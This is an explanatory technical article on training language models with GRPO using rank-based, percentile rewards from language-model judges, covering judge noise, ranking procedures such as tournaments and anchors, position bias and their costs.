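# Rank-based rewards from language-model judges in reinforcement learning: percentile ranking within a group and collapse onto a template

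## Reinforcement learning on answers that only a judge can grade

Rank-based rewards are a way to train a language model on tasks whose answers no program can check. The model writes several answers to the same request, a second language model ranks them from best to worst, and training makes the answers near the top more likely and those near the bottom less likely. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own outputs instead of from examples to copy. Reinforcement learning works well in mathematics and programming, where software can compare a final number or run tests, but much of what people ask language models to do can't be checked this way.

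In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to plan trips and to write research reports from web searches. In one of their examples, a traveler with heavy luggage wants to leave Beijing at 18:30, reach Tianjin by 22:00, spend little, and change trains as rarely as possible. A program can check the arrival time, but it can't settle whether a cheap route with one change is better for this traveler than a more expensive direct train. Reports are even harder to check, because two good ones on the same question can have almost no sentences in common.

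The model being trained is the policy. Each complete answer it samples is a rollout. For an agent, a rollout is the whole run, including the searches and tool calls that led to the answer. The rollouts sampled for one prompt form a group and are called siblings. A language model, called the judge, grades the answers, usually using a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. Zhang and colleagues evaluate research reports on seven criteria, including coverage, accuracy and depth.

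The simplest method is pointwise scoring, in which the judge sees one rollout, without the others in its group, and returns a number. In the pointwise baselines in *RankBuffer* (2026), the judge scores each rollout once from 0 to 10 against weighted rubrics written for that query, and the software rescales the score to between −1 and 1. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes another common design, in which the judge answers yes or no on each criterion and the score is the normalized sum of the weights of the criteria met.

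### One training step

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) turns these rewards into an update. Older methods train a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO instead uses the group's average reward, as Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) show in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*.

A step begins with the policy sampling G answers to one prompt; Zhang and colleagues used 16 for travel plans and 8 for research reports. The judge gives answer i a reward r<sub>i</sub>. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation σ, which yields the advantage:

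$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma + \varepsilon}$$

The constant ε is tiny and only prevents division by zero. The algorithm then makes the policy more likely to produce answers with a positive advantage and less likely to produce answers with a negative one, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer gets the same advantage, so the greeting at the top of a travel plan gets as much credit as the well-chosen hotel. The full objective also limits the size of each step and often adds a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model.

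Suppose the judge gives four travel plans 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation 0.224, so the advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The third plan may be usable, but training still makes it less likely because it scored below the group mean.

If a stricter judge takes 0.2 off every score, the mean also falls by 0.2 and the advantages don't change. They also don't change if a judge uses only half the range, because the standard deviation halves along with the differences from the mean. In a group of two answers, the better one gets +1 and the worse one gets −1 (ignoring ε), whether the scores were 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.51 and 0.50. For groups of two, then, GRPO already responds only to which answer won, as *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) derives formally.

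If the judge gives all four plans the same score, whether 0.8 or 0.2, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes no gradient, as Mishra and colleagues point out. The policy learns only from score differences between plans in the same group, and pointwise scores are weakest at capturing those differences.

### What goes wrong with scores given one at a time

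A pointwise score has no fixed scale. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a pre-registered audit of language models that graded essays, each judge had its own severity, and correcting for it reduced the errors but did not remove them. Severity alone does no harm in GRPO, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean score. Shifts that affect only some responses in a group are the problem. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) reports that judges can score the same response differently when only its presentation changes. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) finds that judges favor score options at particular positions in the rubric, and that reordering the criteria shifts the scores. Part of this rubric effect should cancel when all responses in a group are graded with the same rubric in the same order.

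The choice of judge affects the trained model. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model on medical and scientific questions with each of five judges, and the results varied substantially. A constant offset between the judges' scores can't explain this variation, because GRPO removes it. Presumably the judges ranked answers to the same question differently or left different gaps between their scores.

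Judges also give many answers the same or similar scores. Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *GRRM*, had judges score translations one by one on seven test sets. Gemini-2.5-Pro gave the maximum score to between 28% and 64% of them, depending on the set, and DeepSeek-R1 to between 19% and 47%. If every translation in a group gets the maximum score, the group provides no training signal, however much the translations differ. Judges also compress differences below the maximum. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a difference of one point in the reference label moved the judges' scores by only 0.29 to 0.44 points on average. GRPO would correct for uniform compression because it divides by the scores' standard deviation, but when that deviation is small, the division also amplifies any noise in the scores.

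Judge scores do not always bunch together. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) used task-specific rubrics and a judge that could use tools, and the scores took more than 90 distinct values on a scale of 0 to 100, with at most 1.5% of them at 100. However, these figures pool thousands of scores across whole benchmarks, so answers in the same group could still have similar scores.

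The third weakness is that scores change when the judge grades the same answer again. *Rating Roulette* (2025) measures this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Over three runs on the benchmark MT-Bench, three judges reached only 0.27 to 0.56, and the most consistent, Qwen 3, gave the same judgment all three times in 61.3% of cases. Newer judges appear much more consistent, with alphas of 0.84 to 0.99 across fourteen models in *Reliability without Validity* (2026), but they were choosing the better of two answers, which leaves less room for variation than scoring does.

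Some of the variation between a judge's repeated scores comes from the developer's choice of temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, a temperature of 0.7 accounted for 38% to 100% of this variation, depending on the judge. Setting the temperature to zero removes that part, but only one of the eleven judges then gave fully repeatable scores. Even a repeatable score can be wrong about a particular answer in the group.

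### When noise decides the update

Zhang and colleagues combine bunching and noise into one argument, which they call "discriminative collapse". As the policy improves during training, its answers to a prompt become more alike and their scores crowd into a narrow band, for instance 0.8 to 0.9 on a scale that ends at 1. The judge's noise, which comes from random decoding or a bias toward longer answers, does not shrink as the scores converge. GRPO then divides score differences by their small standard deviation, which amplifies the noise into a full-sized training signal.

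Four travel plans with invented scores illustrate the mechanism. The plans score between 0.84 and 0.87, and a second round of judging changes their scores by 0.01 to 0.03.

| Plan | First score | Advantage | Second score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.84 | −1.34 | 0.87 | +1.34 |
| B | 0.85 | −0.45 | 0.84 | −1.34 |
| C | 0.86 | +0.45 | 0.85 | −0.45 |
| D | 0.87 | +1.34 | 0.86 | +0.45 |

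The first round gives the same advantages as the earlier scores of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, although the differences between scores are now twenty times smaller. After the second round, plan A goes from the most discouraged answer to the most encouraged, even though its text hasn't changed. Even moderate noise can scramble the order of such a group. If the error in each score follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.01, the judge ranks two plans that truly differ by 0.01 correctly 76% of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.03, this falls to 59%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

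The evidence in *ArenaRL* comes from one example query, for which Zhang and colleagues scored the rollouts repeatedly and found noise comparable to the spread of scores within the group. They measured that spread in a single round of scoring, so it already includes the noise, and the true differences in quality are smaller than it suggests. If a group's scores have a standard deviation of 0.030 and the noise alone accounts for 0.025, true differences in quality explain only about 30% of the variance. One query does not establish how common the problem is or how early in training it begins.

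Work in neighboring fields also shows small score differences being magnified. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, found this in image generation, using learned reward models (networks trained to output a quality score) instead of a language-model judge. Near-identical scores turned into large advantages, and the reward kept rising while the pictures drifted into an unnaturally dark style. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) gives an extreme case from recommendation, where the reward is the share of people who named an item. If one list in a group of eight includes an item that only one person out of 40 named, and the other seven lists include no named items, that list gets an advantage of about 2.65, the same as if all 40 people had named the item. The paper treats this as a worst case, not a typical one.

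An obvious remedy is to stop dividing by the standard deviation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies the handling of the standard deviation as the real difference between these three algorithms, and Dr. GRPO leaves the division out. Plans A to D would then have advantages between −0.015 and +0.015, and the noise would not be amplified. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the change with a learned reward model. The trained policy's win rate rose from 48.7% to 52.6% on the benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0, and from 61.1% to 68.1% on creative-writing prompts from ArenaHard. On mathematics, with error-free rewards of 0 or 1, the division made little difference. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) also omitted the division when using GRPO to train a judge, to avoid amplifying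 small differences in calibration.

Dropping the division reduces the noise, but it doesn't help when sibling responses tie at the maximum score, and it can't correct a wrong order. Wang and colleagues also object that smaller steps still move the policy toward whatever the scorer overrates.

### Ranking the siblings instead

*Think Before You Score* (2026) keeps pointwise scores because the number of evaluations grows only linearly with group size. A group of eight needs eight evaluations, while comparing every pair takes 28. Pointwise scores can also show that all eight plans are bad, whereas a ranking would still put one of them first. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of rankings in their own method.

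The argument for ranking is that judges compare answers more accurately than they score them. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) tested this in a pre-registered experiment on 2,046 written descriptions of how a simulated lunar landing continued. Two Gemini models scored each description from 0 to 10 and, separately, ranked the descriptions in each set. The simulator's rewards gave the true order. The two models' scores tied on 47% and 50% of pairs. With a tie counted as half right, the scores ordered 57% and 55% of pairs correctly, and the rankings 64% and 66%. The stronger model ranked more accurately than the weaker one but scored less accurately, because its scores clustered at 0 and 9. Yang and colleagues found a larger gap on translations, where Gemini-2.5-Pro averaged 56% accuracy when it scored candidates one at a time and 70% when it was given them together. In the landing test, however,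 every format was close to chance on pairs of nearly equal quality, and discriminative collapse concerns such pairs within a group.

Zhang and colleagues propose replacing the scores with a ranking. The judge ranks the rollouts in a group, and each rollout is rewarded by its place. A common form is the percentile reward, which is the share of the other rollouts in the group that a rollout beats. If the judge ranked plans A to D in the order of their first scores, their percentile rewards would be 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation would give −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, the same advantages as before. Ranking doesn't remove the magnification, so it can help in such a group only if it gets the order right more often.

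## Getting a ranking from a language-model judge

Suppose the policy has written eight travel plans for one prompt, P1 to P8, numbered from best to worst by true quality. To recover this order, the judge can read all eight plans at once, compare them two at a time, or compare each one with stored answers from outside the group. The choice of method determines how much compute the ranking takes and which mistakes it contains.

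### All eight plans in one call

The procedure that uses the least compute puts all eight plans in one prompt. In *RankBuffer*, the judge gets the user's request, the weighted rubric and the numbered answers, and must return the numbers from worst to best, each exactly once. The reply to this listwise call is a complete ranking without ties. However, keeping eight texts apart is difficult for the judge. *RankBuffer* limits each answer to 4,096 tokens, so eight answers can total nearly 33,000 tokens, and agent runs or research reports can be much longer.

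*RULER*, the general-purpose reward in OpenPipe's agent-training library ART, is a borderline case between ranking and scoring. The judge reads all the runs in a group together but gives each a score from 0 to 1, and the scores go straight into GRPO. The gaps between scores affect the advantages, although OpenPipe argues that only the relative ranking matters because GRPO normalizes scores within the group. In the documentation's example, three jokes score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, which gives advantages of +1.22, 0 and −1.22. If the judge had given the second joke 0.8, the order would be the same, but the advantages would be +0.84, +0.56 and −1.40. Two runs can also get the same score. OpenPipe recommends groups of four to eight because very large groups can confuse the judge, which presumably applies to listwise ranking too.

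### All 28 pairs

If the judge compares all 28 pairs, each plan takes part in seven comparisons, and its number of wins determines its rank. This is the Copeland method from voting theory. An error-free judge would give P1 seven wins, P2 six, and so on down to zero for P8. Dividing a plan's wins by seven gives its percentile reward.

Using many comparisons makes the ranking less sensitive to mistakes. If the judge wrongly prefers P8 to P1 but gets every other pair right, P1 still has six wins and ties with P2 for first place.

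*SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses this method with a model that judges its own answers. The model samples four answers per prompt and judges each of the six pairs four times, which takes 24 calls. The same scheme would take 112 calls for a group of eight.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, call their version self-competitive ranking and say it takes on the order of m log m calls to rank m answers. That figure is wrong. Their appendix gives the number as m(m − 1)/2, and their pseudocode loops over every unordered pair, so the number of calls grows with the square of m. The difference is small for eight answers (28 calls instead of 24, using base-2 logarithms) but large for 16 (120 instead of 64).

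### Knockout tournaments

A knockout among eight answers finds a winner in seven comparisons, because each comparison eliminates one answer. In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) shuffle the answers and pair them off. The winner of each pair gets a point and goes on to the next round. The champion ends with three points, the runner-up with two, the losing semifinalists with one each, and the other four answers with none.

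A single knockout gives a coarse ranking that depends on the draw. Even with an error-free judge, P2 meets P1 in the first round one time in seven and then gets zero points, the same as P8. It reaches the final only four times in seven. A single wrong verdict can also leave P1 with zero points. Yang and colleagues therefore repeat the knockout with new draws and add up the points. Three knockouts take 21 calls, and four take 28, as many as comparing all pairs. They also tested three-call tournaments in which the judge reads four answers at a time and picks two to advance, until two remain.

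Repeating the knockout more times should make the ranking more reliable, but the trained policies did not improve steadily with more repeats. After one pass through the training prompts (an epoch), the policy scored 42.4 on Deep Research Bench with one knockout per group, 51.0 with two, 52.3 with three and 46.3 with four. After the second epoch, the score with four knockouts was the highest, at 55.0, and the score with three had dropped to 47.8. Each figure comes from a single training run, so much of this unevenness is probably variation between runs.

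Call counts are also a poor guide to training time. A knockout takes seven calls and pointwise scoring takes eight, yet training took 59.7 hours with one knockout per group and 11.5 hours with pointwise scores. Each additional knockout added only three to five hours. One likely reason is that the rounds of a knockout must run one after another, while repeated knockouts can run in parallel. But the all-pairs method was the slowest, at 88.6 hours, even though its comparisons can also run in parallel.

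### Seeding the knockout

In *ArenaRL*, Zhang and colleagues reduce the luck of the draw by seeding the knockout. The policy writes one of the eight plans by greedy decoding, which means that it always picks the most probable next token. This plan serves as the anchor. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. The judge compares each of the seven other plans with the anchor and scores both. The anchor's own score is the average over its seven comparisons.
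2. The software sorts the eight scores into seeds 1 to 8, then pairs seed 1 with 8, 2 with 7, 3 with 6 and 4 with 5.
3. The winners play on. If the higher seed always wins, the semifinals are 1 against 3 and 2 against 4, and seeds 1 and 2 meet in the final.
4. The champion ranks first and the losing finalist second. Accumulated scores decide the order of the two losing semifinalists and of the four plans that lost in the first round.

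For eight answers, seeding and the knockout take seven comparisons each. The judge sees each compared pair in both orders, so the 14 comparisons take 28 calls, as many as judging all pairs once. Judging all pairs in both orders takes 56. In larger groups, the seeded knockout takes fewer calls than either. For 16 answers, it takes 60 calls, while judging all pairs in both orders takes 240.

The procedure still relies on scores. Wins and losses separate the plans into only four tiers, and the order within a tier depends on scores the judge gave in matches against different opponents. The published pseudocode also awards a drawn match to the plan listed second, which in the first round is the lower seed.

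Zhang and colleagues compared five tournament formats by training a policy with each, in groups of eight. The table gives the share of test prompts on which judges preferred the policy's plan to a reference plan from a strong commercial model, leaving out ties. Before reinforcement learning, this share was 16.4%.

| Tournament form | Comparisons per group | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the greedy plan only | 7 | 27.8% |
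| Swiss system (three rounds between plans with equal records) | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination (out after two losses, random draw) | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 32.5% |
| All pairs | 28 | 32.9% |

On these means, the seeded knockout nearly matches all pairs while using half as many comparisons. But its lead over the anchor comparison comes entirely from one of the five subtasks, the search for nearby places. There it won 69.9%, compared with 41.3% for the anchor comparison and 66.3% for all pairs. On the other four subtasks it averaged 23.2%, slightly less than the anchor comparison (24.4%) and all pairs (24.5%). Each subtask has only 50 test prompts. The experiment measures the quality of the trained policies, so it doesn't directly show how often each form ranked the answers correctly.

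### Anchors from outside the group

The second method in *RRC* compares answers with fixed reference answers, called anchors, instead of with each other. Before training, a reference model writes several anchors for each prompt. During training, the judge compares every new answer with every anchor, and the answers are ranked by how many anchors they beat.

Wang and colleagues present this as the more efficient method. By their formula, m answers and n anchors take m × n calls, which is fewer than comparing all pairs only if n is smaller than (m − 1)/2. For eight answers, that means at most three anchors. Their default is eight anchors, which takes 64 calls for eight answers, compared with 28 for all pairs. Eight anchors save calls only in groups of at least 18 answers.

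They also argue that fixed anchors provide a stable standard, since an answer's reward doesn't fall merely because the policy's other answers have improved. The reward is stable in this sense, but GRPO then subtracts the group's average reward, so an answer's advantage still depends on the other answers in the group. Fixed anchors also become too easy to beat as the policy improves. Once all eight plans beat every anchor, they tie and the prompt contributes no gradient.

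*RankBuffer* updates its anchors during training. For each prompt, it stores the anchors as a list of answers ordered from worst to best. The list starts with four answers from Nectar, a dataset with seven ranked answers per prompt. The judge reads the whole list and one new plan, then returns the plan's position in the list. Eight such calls, one for each plan, can run in parallel and sort the plans into the five intervals around the four anchors.

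Suppose P1 and P2 land above the top anchor, P3, P4 and P5 in the interval just below it, P6 and P7 one interval lower, and P8 below the bottom anchor. The judge then ranks the plans within each shared interval in one listwise call, which adds three calls here, for a total of 11. With four anchors, the total is always between 9 and 12.

Some of the new plans then join the list. P1 becomes the top anchor and P8 the bottom one, while P4 divides the crowded interval. The software drops an inner anchor if no new answer has landed next to it for three epochs. Over four epochs, the average list grew from 4 to about 7.5 anchors. By the end, answers that had landed above the previous top anchor made up 82% of the best tenth of the lists, so the original anchors had become too easy to beat.

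The evidence that updating the lists helps is mixed. Freezing them after the first epoch lowered the policy's average score on four benchmarks from 57.3 to 55.0, but in a variant that built its first lists from the policy's own answers, freezing raised the average from 55.3 to 56.5. The listwise step seems to matter more, since the average fell to 54.3 without it. Giving the judge only the anchors' labels in order, without their text, lowered the score on AlpacaEval 2 from 82.8 to 51.9.

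Stored lists are useful only if prompts repeat, as in this experiment, where training went through 1,000 prompts four times. The lists can also preserve mistakes, because a misplaced anchor affects every later answer that the judge compares with it.

### What the procedures cost

The table gives the number of judge calls for one group of eight answers. The last column counts an answer every time it appears in a prompt, which is a better measure of compute than the number of calls when answers are long.

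| Procedure | Judge calls | Both orders included? | Answers read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise scoring, for comparison | 8 | does not apply | 8 |
| One listwise call, or RULER | 1 | no | 8 |
| All pairs, one verdict each | 28 | no (56 calls with both) | 56 |
| All pairs, four verdicts each | 112 | yes, two verdicts per order | 224 |
| One knockout | 7 | no, shuffled | 14 |
| Three knockouts | 21 | no, shuffled | 42 |
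| One tournament in groups of four | 3 | no, shuffled | 12 |
| Seeded knockout (14 comparisons) | 28 | yes | 56 |
| Eight fixed anchors | 64 | no, random positions | 128 |
| Stored list of four anchors | 9 to 12 | no | 44 to 48 |

*RankBuffer* measures most of these procedures with the same policy and judge. Over about 4,000 groups, the stored list averaged 9.2 calls per group, three knockouts 21.0, the seeded knockout 25.3 and all pairs about 26. Some of these averages are lower than the counts in the table, partly because they exclude replies that the software could not parse. The stored list used 64% fewer calls than the seeded knockout but only 43% fewer tokens, because every insertion call includes the anchors.

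Most of the trained policies had similar average scores, with 57.5 for the seeded knockout, 57.3 for the stored list and 56.8 for three knockouts. Two versions of all pairs, which differ mainly in how they turn wins into rewards, scored 57.7 and 56.4. If two such similar procedures can differ by 1.3 points, the gaps between these methods are too small to establish a winner. Only the policy trained with fixed anchors was clearly behind, at 51.6, and that run used seven answers from Nectar instead of anchors from a reference model.

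### When the verdict depends on position

Judges often prefer an answer because of its position in the prompt. The usual test is to swap the two answers and ask again. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges had to pick a winner, and the swap reversed between 24% and 53% of their verdicts. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found inconsistent verdicts on 25% to 76% of pairs for three smaller models. For long answers, *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini chose the same position both times for 78.7% of the pairs in one dataset.

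Judges differ in which position they favor and how strongly. *BayesJudge* (2026) examined 908 pairs of summaries on which Claude Haiku 4.5 was inconsistent. It chose the summary shown second both times for 87% of the pairs, and the summary shown first both times for only one pair. *Reliability without Validity* measured how far the first answer's win rate was from 50% when each pair appeared in both orders. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen3 8B. A judge with a low figure may still be inconsistent, because favoring the first answer in some pairs cancels out favoring the second in others.

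Answers from the same policy are hard for a judge to rank because they are often close in quality. According to the review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), position bias is strongest in such cases.

There are two common remedies for position bias. Zhang and colleagues judge each pair in both orders and add up the scores. *RRC* and *Tournament-GRPO* randomize the positions, which requires no extra calls. Suppose a judge picks the first answer regardless of content in 30% of pairs and the better answer in the rest. With random positions, the better answer wins 85% of the time. With both orders, it wins outright in 70% of pairs and ties in 30%, which also averages 85% if a tie counts as half a win. Judging in both orders therefore removes the randomness due to position, but it doubles the number of calls and still doesn't identify the better answer in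 pairs where the judge picks by position.

Doing neither is risky, especially if the judge is also being trained. When Ou and colleagues stopped swapping positions, their judge developed a preference for the second answer, and the policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 54.0%, compared with 59.9% with swapping.

### Random verdicts and cycles

A judge that samples its words can also give different verdicts on the same pair in the same order, so Wang and colleagues ask it eight times and take the majority verdict. If each verdict is right 70% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority is right 87% of the time, with ties broken by a coin toss. For nearly equal answers, a single verdict may be right only 55% of the time, which voting raises to just 61%. Voting doesn't help against errors that the judge repeats each time, such as those caused by a preference for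 long answers, or at settings where the judge always returns the same verdict.

Voting also takes many calls to the judge, since eight votes on each of 28 pairs make 224 calls. In the *RRC* experiments with the larger judge and fixed anchors, voting raised the score on AlpacaEval 2 from 39.4% to 41.3%. For a policy that answered without writing out its reasoning first, the score fell from 35.2% to 34.8%.

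Verdicts can also contradict each other. Suppose the judge prefers plan A to B, B to C, and C to A. Each plan then has one win and one loss, so the Copeland method, which counts wins, leaves all three tied, although Ou and colleagues credit it with resolving such cycles. A knockout tournament does produce a winner, but the winner depends on the order of the matches. C wins if A plays B first, and A wins if B plays C first.

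The Kemeny rule resolves a cycle by choosing the order that contradicts the fewest votes. Suppose eight votes on each pair came out as follows:

- A beats B by 7 to 1.
- B beats C by 6 to 2.
- C beats A by 5 to 3.

The order A, B, C contradicts eight votes: one for B over A, two for C over B and five for C over A. The order C, A, B contradicts ten, and the other four orders contradict between 12 and 16. The rule therefore picks A, B, C, which overrules the closest result, C over A. With only one vote per pair, three of the orders would tie at one contradicted vote each, so the rule is useful here only with repeated votes.

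Eight answers have 40,320 possible orders, which a computer can check one by one. Wang and colleagues use a faster approximation that goes through the results from the clearest to the closest and accepts each one unless it would complete a cycle. In the example, it accepts A over B and B over C, then skips C over A. Leaving this step out lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score by 0.6 points with the smaller judge and 1.9 points with the larger one.

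Ou and colleagues also train the judge, rewarding verdicts that agree with the overall ranking. This encourages consistency but not necessarily accuracy. For example, a judge that always prefers the longer answer never produces a cycle, even if the longer answer is often worse.

### Choosing a procedure

For short answers in groups of up to eight, a listwise call is the natural first choice. Making four listwise calls with the answers in different random orders would average out some of the position bias. For a group of eight, the judge would then read 32 answers, still fewer than the 56 it would read if it compared every pair.

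Comparing two answers at a time works better when the answers are long. This applies especially to agents, since the judge in *ArenaRL* also reads the reasoning and tool calls behind each answer. In a group of eight, comparing every pair, with the two answers in random positions, takes 28 calls, the same as the seeded knockout. A wrong verdict affects the ranking less, and all the calls can run in parallel, so seeding has little benefit at this size.

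For 16 answers, the seeded knockout takes 60 calls, half as many as judging every pair once. Using groups of 16 instead of smaller ones may be worth the extra calls. In *ArenaRL*, the mean win rate rose from 32.5% with groups of eight to 41.8% with groups of 16, although the policy also had twice as many answers to learn from at each step.

If 28 calls per group are too many, two knockout tournaments take 14 and three take 21. A stored list takes about nine, but the prompts must recur, and the list must start from answers that are already ranked or from a first group ranked in a listwise call. Fixed anchors make sense only when they are few and the group is large. Any spare calls should go first to judging each pair in both orders, because repeated votes in the same order repeat the position bias.

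## Turning ranks into percentile rewards

Once the judge has ordered the eight travel plans, software has to turn their places into numbers that GRPO can use. Zhang and colleagues number the places from 0 for the best plan to G − 1 for the worst and compute

$$r_i = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{rank}_i}{G-1}$$

This is the percentile reward. Niu, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Absolute to Relative*, use the same formula under the name "pure relative reward". Counting wins directly gives the same number and also covers ties:

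$$r_i = \frac{\text{siblings beaten} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{siblings tied}}{G-1}$$

The two forms agree as long as tied plans share the average of the places they occupy. If two plans tie for places 1 and 2, both get rank 1.5 and a reward of 1 − 1.5/7 = 0.786. Each beats five siblings and ties with one, and counting the tie as half a win gives 5.5/7, which is also 0.786.

For a strict ranking of eight plans, GRPO then produces these advantages:

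| Plan | Rank | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0 | 1 | +1.53 |
| P2 | 1 | 6/7 = 0.857 | +1.09 |
| P3 | 2 | 5/7 = 0.714 | +0.65 |
| P4 | 3 | 4/7 = 0.571 | +0.22 |
| P5 | 4 | 3/7 = 0.429 | −0.22 |
| P6 | 5 | 2/7 = 0.286 | −0.65 |
| P7 | 6 | 1/7 = 0.143 | −1.09 |
| P8 | 7 | 0 | −1.53 |

The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.327, so P1's advantage is (1 − 0.5)/0.327 = 1.53. (Software that uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by G − 1 instead of G, gets 0.350 and an advantage of 1.43.) For a group of any size G, the standard deviation is √((G + 1)/(12(G − 1))) and the top advantage is √(3(G − 1)/(G + 1)). The top advantage is 1.34 in a group of four and 1.63 in a group of 16, and it always stays below √3, or about 1.73.

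### Adding a format reward

Some implementations spread the ranks from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1. This alone doesn't change the advantages, because normalization removes both the shift in the mean and the doubling of the standard deviation. The scale does matter when a second reward is added. In *RRC*, when the policy had to write out its reasoning, Wang and colleagues added 1 to the reward of every answer with the required structure and 0.1 for each win over another answer in its group. In a group of eight, wins add at most 0.7, so a badly formatted answer always scores lower than a well-formatted one.

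Suppose P1 is the best plan but the only one that misses the format. Its advantage depends on the scale of the rank reward:

| Rank reward runs from | P1's total reward | Advantage of P1 | Advantage of P2 | Advantage of P8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.7 | 0.7 | −1.93 | +1.38 | −0.83 |
| 0 to 1 | 1.0 | −1.24 | +1.59 | −1.24 |
| −1 to 1 | 1.0 | +0.23 | +1.56 | −1.63 |

With the widest scale, training encourages the badly formatted plan. With the other two it discourages it.

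Wang and colleagues varied the reward per win from 0.05 to 10. Results were stable up to 0.5 and got worse above 1. They suspect that large factors amplify noise and destabilize the normalization, but GRPO divides out a common factor. If these runs included the format reward, a simpler explanation is that it became too small relative to the reward for wins to matter. At 1 per win, correct formatting adds no more reward than beating one more response in the group.

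Sorting avoids the need to choose a scale. If software moves every badly formatted answer to the bottom of the ranking before computing percentiles, P1 gets −1.53.

### A flat reward curve and updates of fixed size

Each comparison between two responses in a group produces one win, or half a win for each response if they tie. A group of G responses has G(G − 1)/2 pairs, so dividing each response's wins by its G − 1 comparisons gives rewards that always add up to G/2, with a mean of one half. The training curve therefore stays at 0.5 whether the policy improves, stays the same or gets worse. People can monitor progress through the reward only if the ranking comes from underlying scores that they can plot separately, or if the policy also competes against opponents from outside the group.

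The spread of the rewards is also constant. Every strictly ranked group of eight gets the advantages in the first table, whether its plans range from an excellent one to one that misses the train or differ by only a few words. The update therefore gives prompts of both kinds the same weight.

Leaving out the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, shrinks the update when scores lie close together. It does not have this effect with strict percentile rewards, because their standard deviation is 0.327 in every group of eight. Leaving out the division then multiplies all advantages by the same constant, so groups with answers of nearly equal quality still count as much as the others.

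### The policy as its own opponent

The siblings are independent samples from the policy. If the judge's verdict on two answers doesn't depend on the rest of the group, each sibling is a fresh opponent, and the expected reward of an answer y to a prompt x is its probability of beating one:

$$\mathbb{E}[r(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi}\big[P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big]$$

Here π is the policy and P(y ≻ y′ | x) is the probability that the judge prefers y to y′. Seven siblings give only a rough estimate. A plan that beats 60% of the policy's answers gets an average reward of 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.19 due solely to which siblings are sampled.

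In *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models via Group Preference Reward Shaping*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe how, as the group grows very large, an answer's reward becomes its quantile among everything the current policy would write. They also prove that the updated policy beats the previous one at least half the time. The proof assumes unlimited samples, an exactly solved optimization step and no KL penalty toward the reference model.

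Beating the previous policy at every step does not guarantee beating the original one. To get that guarantee, Zhu and colleagues weight each sibling by how likely the reference model was to write it, relative to the current policy. The weighting made little difference in their test on the dialogue dataset Anthropic-HH, where the weighted version won 65.4% of comparisons with the starting model and the unweighted version won 65.0%, averaged over two policies.

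Training against one's own samples is a form of self-play, and game theory describes where it leads. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, define a game in which two players each choose a policy and each player's payoff is the probability that its answer wins. The two payoffs always add up to 1. They look for

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

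the policy whose worst result against any opponent is as good as possible. If both players use it, neither can gain by switching, which makes it a Nash equilibrium. No other policy beats it more than half the time.

An equilibrium exists even when preferences are cyclic. In an example from Munos and colleagues, a population made up of three kinds of people prefers the second answer to the first, the first to the third, and the third to the second, each by two to one. The equilibrium gives each answer a third of the time. A reward model has to put the answers on one scale, and a tiny shift in the population can change which answer the trained policy always gives. Without a KL penalty, mixing answers is optimal only when the judge's preferences contain cycles or ties. When one answer beats every other, the equilibrium is to give that answer every time.

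Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this game requires training only one policy. Since the game is symmetric, two players who start out equal and follow the same learning rule would stay equal, so a single policy can play both sides. In practice, they sample several attempts from the policy, compare them in pairs and reward each with its share of wins. This share is the percentile reward, although they tested it on simulated control tasks, not on language models. *REBEL* (2024) carries the method over to language models and notes that the reward function changes with every iteration because the opponent changes.

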